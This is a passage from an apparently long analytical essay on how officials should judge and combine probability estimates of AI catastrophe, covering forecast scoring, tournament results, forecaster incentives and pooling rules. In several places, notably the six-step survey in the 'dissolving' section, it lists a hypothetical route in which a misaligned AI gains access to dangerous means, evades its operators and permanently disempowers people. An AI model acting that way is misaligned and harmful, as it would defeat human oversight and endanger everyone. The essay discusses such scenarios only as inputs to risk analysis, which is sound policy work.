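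A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied to them with the example of nuclear war, which lies somewhere in between. Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and there have been several close calls since. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting their next use to forecasting a modern American presidential election from the contests held before 1804. He still thought forecasting worthwhile because it makes analysts ask which events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would raise the danger. This is a good reason to attempt a forecast but a weaker reason to rely on the number, since an official could learn from the exercise what to watch for and still not know whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%.

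Asteroid impact shows what a well-founded estimate requires. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and used them to plot a curve relating the energy of an impact to its frequency. Because the same physical process produces small and large impacts, they can extend the curve to estimate the frequency of impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. They then use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate the energy at which dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. The risk of such a catastrophe is the frequency of impacts above that energy.

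A long record of past events is not enough on its own to make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, which follow a regular curve relating deaths to frequency. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve could make the true figure a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a great deal during the fifty years.

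AI has killed too few people for anyone to draw such a curve, and a curve based on today's systems would not describe the future systems that people fear. For the same reason, Harford's hope that we might learn about larger AI disasters from forecasts of smaller ones holds only if similar failures cause both. For example, a faulty trading program that loses a billion dollars is poor evidence about a model that deliberately evades its operators.

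Even for asteroids, policymakers have to rely partly on judgement, because astronomers can say how often a large one will be on course for Earth but not how likely people are to deflect it. They do have a clear baseline, though, which is the risk if nobody does anything. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that work. An analyst can still use probabilities to compare two stated policies, as the Delphi panel described in the previous section did, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that they are useless here.

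Lack of precedent is also no reason to assume that a risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody would believe an unexplained 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. A reader responded with a case in which reliable but vague information arrives that aliens will land in twenty years. Governments would have no reference class and little theory for predicting what the aliens would do, but few would decide that they need not prepare. The two cases differ in how good the evidence is that something is coming, and the dispute over AI is partly about how good that evidence is.

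### Models without a test

A forecaster who has a trustworthy model of how something works can make an estimate without past cases. The best-known attempt to do this for AI is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, would arrive. Cotra first projected how fast developers were gaining computing power, adjusting for improvements in how efficiently they use it. She then guessed how much computing power AGI would need by taking a weighted average of five comparisons, including one with the human brain. Her estimate of when AGI would arrive was the point at which developers would have that much computing power.

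Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind such models far more tenuous than those used for asteroids. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a more mixed verdict. Most of Cotra's assumptions held up well against her critics, and progress since 2020 has come largely from computing power, but her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. That judgement is provisional, since there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. If it is right, a forecaster can get most of the inputs right and still miss by two decades. The model also estimates only when AGI will arrive, not whether anyone would lose control of it.

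People who estimate the probability of losing control of AI usually break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor gave a 95% chance that AGI arrives within a century, 65% that developers build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy, 20% that alignment then fails, 50% that misaligned systems are able to take over, and 15% that no well-behaved AI stops them. The product is 0.9%. Raising the last three figures by half, to 30%, 75% and 22.5%, would hardly look like a change of opinion, but it would raise the product to 3.1%.

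Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also gives a wrong estimate when the steps are related. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on even odds of surviving each of six stages. But, as titotal explains, a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones. The same could be true of AI. A system that has defeated its developers' attempts at alignment has shown some of the ability it would need to defeat other defences, so the probabilities of later steps should be higher than they would be for an average system.

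### Numbers that rest on judgement

The remaining estimates are subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants had months to persuade one another and were paid for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons contained speculation of the kind anyone might offer. One was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

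A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One person's estimate can also change a lot. Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* reports that the economist Noah Smith raised his tenfold within a year. Smith explained that he had earlier been thinking mainly about long-term dangers, so his new figure partly reflects a wider set of dangers, which an official who saw only the two numbers would not know.

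The Metaculus manager replies that people who give up numbers have to use words, which are worse. A former CIA analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to phrases such as "almost certainly not", and their answers covered wide ranges. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings anyway. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that her figure is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. So they too have a magnitude in mind, and without Khan's number, the word "techno-optimist" would have hidden how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

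Numbers also let other people find inconsistencies that phrases such as "very unlikely" and "less unlikely" would hide. The manager imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at about one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic might raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one in a thousand risk means the overall risk is already at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate.

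A wide spread between estimates matters little if they all warrant much the same response. A reader quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction both warrant reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is plausible for those two numbers but much less so for 17% and one in a million, and published estimates cover that range too.

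### Can a record of accuracy settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise three difficulties with trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate on the basis of past accuracy. First, skill may not carry over from one subject to another. For example, people would not trust a forecast about aliens just because the forecaster had predicted many elections correctly. Second, forecasts for 2100 take too long to check. Third, it is very hard to tell from track records who exaggerates rare risks, because rare events hardly ever happen.

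The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the wait by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The method has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works less well when there is little evidence to find, because participants can score highly by staying close to a median forecast that everyone has already seen.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to compare because their scores usually differ very little. Two scores are common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the best possible score is zero. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.1%, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001,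 and their logarithmic scores are about −0.001 and −0.01. These differences are too small to notice among the much larger ones from everyday questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. Forecaster F always reports it, and forecaster G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

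Their calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01, d be F's average advantage per forecast, and V be the variance of the difference between one score of F's and one of G's. The number of forecasts each must make is about

N = 1.645² × V / d²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence in one direction.

F gains an advantage only on events whose true probability p is below ε. Under the Brier score the expected advantage on such an event is (ε − p)², and averaged over all events this comes to ε³/3. Under the logarithmic score it is

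p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which averages to about ε²/4.

When F and G forecast different events, V is the sum of their separate variances, and nearly all of it comes from luck. One of them may have been given more events with a probability near 50%, on which nobody can score well. When both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out. Their answers, and therefore their scores, are identical on 99% of the questions, so V comes only from the other 1%.

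| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage, d | ε²/4, or 0.000025 | ε³/3, or 0.00000033 |
| V, different events | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Forecasts each must make, different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| V, same events | ε²/4, or 0.000025 | ε⁴/3, or 0.0000000033 |
| Forecasts each must make, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score is about twenty times too low for their own set-up, because they worked out only how N grows as ε shrinks (as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and left out the constants. Switching to shared questions has a much larger effect, cutting the requirement by a factor of about 20,000 under one rule and more than 20 million under the other. Only about 1,100 of the 108,000 shared questions concern events with probabilities below 1%, and on average five or six of those events happen. With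 so few, the formula is a rough approximation, and allowing for that raises each of the last two figures by roughly a quarter.

An organiser who asked only about rare events could therefore separate F from G with somewhat more than a thousand questions. Larger errors would take fewer questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the problem with one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and 300 questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on the 1%.

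Scoring can therefore detect such exaggeration in principle, but almost nobody has a long enough record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Few people have answered a thousand questions about rare events, and an ordinary leaderboard mixes such questions with ones about everyday events.

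AI systems may remove part of this obstacle, because they can answer huge numbers of questions cheaply. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, but compares their recent tournament results to exhibition matches. AI systems have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how a law would change crime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Policy depends on such questions. Even a thousand well-scored forecasts about bridge collapses and rare diseases would not show whether the forecaster understood superintelligence. The argument from rare events thus becomes a version of the argument from the missing reference class, and in that form it is hard to answer.

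Even short-term forecasts can provide little evidence about whose probabilities are more accurate. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put a "maybe 20%" chance on AI misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or wider damage. If the year passes without such disruption, that favours someone who said 2% over Shlegeris by only 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Five such years in a row, with the same two forecasts each year, would favour the lower forecast by less than three to one.

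Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring encourages forecasters to give high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so a person with only a vague range in mind has a reason to choose its upper end. They qualify this in a footnote, where they say that the best answer is the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible. The mean is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. That is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, but an official should know that almost all of it comes from the 10% possibility, because ruling that out would lower the estimate to about 0.05%.

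### What resolved forecasts show

Some of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
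|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters who underestimate AI may still overestimate other technologies. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the existing trend. The formula did well partly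 because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen.

Later panels made the same error on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expected AI systems to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but the systems did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. An AI system apparently solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the solution.

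Todd grades his own forecasts too, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the claim that forecasters underestimated AI progress. But he also reports errors in the other direction. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development runs out of control, also described faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic growth or employment.

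The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. The test was weak, since it used 38 questions and only some were about AI. Still, it gives officials no support for choosing between 0.4% and 10% by adopting the p(doom) of the forecasters with the best record.

The resolved questions could bear indirectly on an estimate of catastrophe. Such an estimate combines the chance that very capable AI arrives within the forecast period with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the resolved questions test only the first. One superforecaster might have reached the group's median of 0.38% by multiplying a 76% chance of very capable AI by a 0.5% chance that it would kill everyone. If she then realized she had underestimated AI progress and became certain that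 such AI would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 0.5%. Another might have multiplied 4% by 9.5%, and the same correction would raise his estimate to 9.5%. Whether the superforecasters' surprise at AI progress is a reason to dismiss their estimate therefore depends on which example is closer to how they reasoned.

AI improved quickly without transforming the economy. This also bears on the second factor, but it has two possible explanations. Society may absorb new capabilities slowly, which would leave time to respond to danger, or the systems so far may simply not have been capable enough. The resolved forecasts do not show which explanation is right.

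### Who gives estimates, and what they stand to gain

Narayanan and Kapoor expect published estimates to be too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and those who think it terrifyingly powerful have reason to fear its effects. In the AI safety community, they argue, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which worry about existential risk is common. A few elections would expose a consistent bias in an election forecaster's predictions, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable check.

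titotal, who also doubts that the estimates are informative, gives an example of how modesty can inflate them. A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, and he has overstated the risk about 700-fold by trying not to be overconfident.

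Other selection effects lower the estimates. A person who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to work on building it, so companies tend to employ people who think the risk is smaller or who can tolerate more of it. Some employees who change their minds resign, as Coxon did, and the next survey of company staff leaves them out. titotal adds that people avoid distressing information and tend to expect the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation but set them aside, partly because they think only supporters of restrictions have to prove their case. An official who wants to know how large the risk is has to consider those reasons too.

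Critics also make opposite claims about the financial motives behind AI warnings. eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate* describes the suspicion that warnings of doom are "grim marketing" meant to make AI products seem impressive. The technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. Wennerberg discusses Marx's view but presumes that safety researchers mean what they say. Breakthrough Journal mentions a different theory, that executives call for a slower pace to relieve the enormous cost of the race.

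Companies also have reason to play down the danger, since alarmed legislators may ban their products, and they gain from high estimates of the benefits. When researchers asked several groups how AI would affect economic growth, AI experts were more optimistic than economists, superforecasters and the public. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes this partly to "talking your own book".

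No one has measured the size of these effects, so officials can't correct an estimate for them. An official has no more reason to halve Hubinger's 10% to account for marketing than to double it to account for the pressure to reassure investors. Share prices can't provide a neutral check either. Investors can price in a company's failure, but nobody would survive an extinction to collect on a bet that it was coming. Officials can instead look for claims that don't depend on trusting the speaker, such as the result of an experiment that outsiders can repeat.

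### What a government owes the people it restricts

The last premise is Narayanan and Kapoor's political claim that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, which requires an explanation from the forecaster. They mention rules against releasing AI models openly, in a form that anyone can run and modify. Such rules would deprive companies and users of the benefits of open models.

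Readers objected that uncertainty undermines claims that the risk is low as well as claims that it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how anybody could know that a policy raises it. Their claim needs its own evidence, and they promised to argue for it elsewhere. The objection is right that unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. But it does not remove the state's burden of proof, because a person can be entirely unsure about a danger and still think that the state needs a good reason before it restricts people.

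But it's not obvious that freedom to build is the right starting point. If Hubinger is even roughly right, AI companies are exposing everyone else to a serious danger without asking them, and the people exposed can also say that they reasonably reject the controversial belief that the danger is negligible. Liberal states require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but they don't require a newspaper to prove that an article is harmless before printing it. Part of the disagreement is whether advanced AI is more like the medicine or the article, and Narayanan and Kapoor's principle can't settle that alone.

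Governments also act on expert judgement that isn't based on observed frequencies. One reader remarked that if a large share of national security specialists put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike next year at 5%, no official would dismiss the figure as unscientific. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, likewise argues that even very small odds of extinction are worth discussing. The likely reply is that the specialists could give their reasons, such as troop movements, official doctrine or intercepted messages, and that others could examine them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that forecasts come with an account of the method and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing one and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that only report averages.

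They also accept less justification where less is at stake, as when a government prepares for economic disruption. Policymakers may be able to justify even a burdensome restriction without the extinction estimate. For example, people already use image generators to make sexual images of children, so a legislator who wants to limit open release of those models can argue from a harm that is certain. The debate is then about whether that harm outweighs the benefits of open release.

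### Checking a number before using it

An official who is handed an estimate can work through the following steps, most of which take a phone call or an afternoon's reading.

1. Find the original statement, which would have spared L'Express its mistake over who gave the 10% figure.
2. Write down the event, the deadline and the policies that the speaker assumes.
3. Ask which parts rest on observations, which on a model and which on judgement, and ask for the route from today's systems to the disaster. The route may be useful even if the number is not. Breakthrough Journal criticises a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that set aside nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone. Hundreds of millions of deaths would be reason enough to keep AI away from the warheads.
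4. Ask what would change the speaker's mind by 2030, and by how much. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project searched for such questions together. A speaker who can think of nothing is reporting a fixed conviction.
5. Look up how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out, and in which direction they missed. Count only those that resemble the present question.
6. Find out how the speakers were chosen, who is missing, and what each would gain from a high answer and from a low one.
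7. Put the same questions to anyone who offers a reassuring number. Prakash Narayanan, an investor turned podcast host, puts his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero" while giving a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by then, as Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, reports. A zero claims more certainty than any other estimate, and his clearly depends on what he counts as doom.
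8. Draft the letter that will explain the policy to the people it restricts, and leave the number out. If the remaining reasons would persuade a fair-minded reader, the policy doesn't depend on the estimate. If nothing persuasive remains, the estimate is carrying the whole case, and it needs support closer to what astronomers can offer for asteroids.

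## Combining estimates that disagree

Two estimates can differ widely even when they refer to the same event, deadline and condition. In Lohn's main example, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (here, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. (The 0.12% and 20% in the previous section come from the same project.) An analyst briefing an official on these figures can report the range, average them, give one group more weight, or describe the evidence on each side.

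### Ranges, averages and weights

Reporting the range hides the least disagreement, but its ends depend only on the two most extreme answers. Asking more people can widen the range but never narrow it, so a large survey can look less conclusive than a small one. The middle half of the answers is more stable, but it isn't very useful to an official when there are only two camps. A range also doesn't provide a single probability to multiply by a loss.

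The simplest average is the arithmetic mean, which here is 12.55%, or about 12.6%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999 and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. To pool n estimates, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

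pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

The square root of 999 × 3 is about 54.7, so the pooled odds are 1 to 54.7 and the probability is about 1.8%. An official can therefore receive an estimate of either 12.6% or 1.8% from the same two opinions, depending on how they are combined.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one group is right and the analyst has no idea which. Imagine 2,000 such disputes, with each side right in half of them. About one catastrophe would occur in the 1,000 cases where the sceptics are right and about 250 in the 1,000 where the concerned group is right. That is 251 in 2,000, or 12.55%. An official who planned for 1.8% would expect only 36 catastrophes. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and cannot tell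 which to trust. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean is also much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to answers near zero. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 12.55% to 12.50%, but the geometric mean from 1.8% to 0.06%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks. This is a serious defect if the person who gave that answer is merely overconfident, but an advantage if they know something the others don't, like an engineer who has inspected a bridge when everyone else is guessing about its condition.

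*Aggregating forecasts*, another forum post, cites a practical and a theoretical reason for preferring the geometric mean. The practical reason is accuracy. Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116 and the arithmetic mean had 0.122 (lower is better). Both means gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, their scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting improved accuracy more than the choice of rule did.

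The theoretical reason is external Bayesianity, which means that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose an experiment comes out badly and both groups agree that it should multiply the odds of catastrophe by four. With the geometric mean, the analyst gets 6.8% either way. With the arithmetic mean, the analyst gets 28.8% if the groups revise their estimates before pooling and 36.5% if the pooled estimate is revised instead. Lohn describes the property as not depending on the order in which experts are combined, but in the case he gives, the arithmetic mean doesn't depend on that order either.

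The analyst can also give the groups unequal weights.

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 7.2% |

Giving one group's estimates more weight makes sense when that group has a better record on similar questions, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. Equal weights are not neutral either. If the analyst pools individuals instead of groups, each group's weight depends on how many of its members were invited.

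For these two groups, the arithmetic mean has the stronger case when an official needs one number for an expected loss, because the groups seem to hold rival views of the world and the official can't tell which is right. The geometric mean did better in the accuracy tests, but they used questions that resolved within a few years, and the gap on Metaculus was small. Whichever rule the analyst chooses, the official should see both results, because a policy may look sensible at 12.6% and wasteful at 1.8%.

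### The "dissolving" method

Estimates of AI risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps, and people disagree about each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by a health economist, carries that disagreement through the calculation instead of averaging the estimates for each step at the start. The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why people see no sign of alien civilisations.

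The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming that AGI has been invented, they gave the probability of each of six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. People have strong incentives to use it.
2. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones.
3. Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.
4. The AI gets access to something that lets it do great damage.
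5. Its power grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly everyone.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The average answers ranged from 57% for the fifth step to 97% for the first, and the product of all six averages is 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers together. The geometric mean of the odds across the simulations was 1.6%.

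A simple example shows where such a low figure comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying them gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%. The risk is "probably" low, since three of the four results are below 10%, but someone who had to bet on a catastrophe should use 25%, because the 81% result accounts for most of the average risk.

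The essay's simulations are similarly lopsided. The risk was below 3% in just over half of them and 50% or more in about 5%, with a mean of about 9.7%. The 1.6% figure cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe, because the worst 5% of cases alone contribute at least 2.5% (5% × 50%).

Replacing single numbers with distributions did not lower the mean. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers also gives about 9.7%. The original 18.7% was higher because the economist averaged each step using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extra influence to answers near 100%. The further fall to 1.6% came from summarising the results with a geometric mean. The essay concedes that whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds is debatable, and puts more weight on the finding that most cases are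 low-risk.

The calculation has other weaknesses, some of which the essay lists:

- It treats the steps as unrelated, as Silver did with the stages of Trump's nomination. In the two-step example, if the same experts are gloomy about both steps, the only products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.
- It assumes one AGI and one route to disaster. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 15%.
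- It is sensitive to a few very low answers. When the economist reran it without the most extreme ones, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.
- It treats a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. A respondent who says 50% may think the outcome is a coin toss, or may think that the problem is either easy or hopeless and not know which. The simulations cannot tell these apart.

The method is more useful for deciding what to investigate. The simulations suggested that containment, the fifth step, was the most informative step to study. It was also where the 14 self-described experts differed most from the whole group (76% against 57%). An official would learn more from research that could show whether a misbehaving AI can be contained than from another survey of overall p(doom). The essay calls even a 1.6% chance of such an outcome uncomfortably high.

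### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one, written as [C, N, I]: C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that it won't, and I is their ignorance. Belief, as in the example of the half-hidden die, is C. Plausibility is 1 − N, which equals C + I.

The third number is needed because evidence for a claim can be weak without being evidence against it. In his courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because the other 20% only means that the witness may be unreliable.

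To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn leaves ignorance out and divides the evidence for by all the evidence: p = C / (C + N). This lets him construct triplets in which the two groups have the same Belief:

| Group | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

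Both groups would then think there is very little evidence for catastrophe, but they would disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much remains unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets. Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different Beliefs. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent beings have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

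The formula also fails when an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Such an expert might give [0.15, 0, 0.85], which the formula converts to a probability of 100%. It assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence already seen, which is a poor assumption when the expert has seen so little. An analyst can record such a triplet but should not convert it to a single probability.

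### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur, and asks how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%. He assumes at first that each expert has independent evidence.

If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails to support it, which has weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, higher than either expert's own figure. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against catastrophe.

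If the remainder is all evidence against, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives three results:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so Plausibility is 0.042 too. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

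The table adds the same calculations for the two groups at 0.1% and 25%.

| Method | Experts at 15% and 20% | Groups at 0.1% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| Remainder is ignorance | Belief 32%, Plausibility 100% | Belief 25.1%, Plausibility 100% |
| Remainder is evidence against, Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility 4.2% | Belief and Plausibility 0.03% |
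| Remainder is evidence against, Yager's rule | Belief 3%, Plausibility 32% | Belief 0.03%, Plausibility 25.1% |

The experts at 15% and 20% nearly agree, and the two averages barely differ. Yet the experts' combined Belief can be 3% or 32%, depending on an assumption about what each expert meant. Dempster's rule also gives a result below both estimates, because it counts the experts' doubts as two separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. That would be reasonable if they had run different experiments, but it is hard to defend for AI researchers who have read the same papers.

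For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which extends the geometric mean to triplets. In his example, he treats the same two experts as only 30% reliable, which changes their triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Pooling gives about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], between the two. If the experts had independent evidence, Dempster's and Yager's rules would now nearly agree, with Belief at about 0.08 and Plausibility just under 0.6. However, the 30% figure, which determines most of the result, is itself a judgement.

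Lohn concedes that no combination rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. For example, suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it's concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting diagnoses and assigns 100% to a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, but his main claim is that they communicate risk better.

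### Whether two more questions would change a decision

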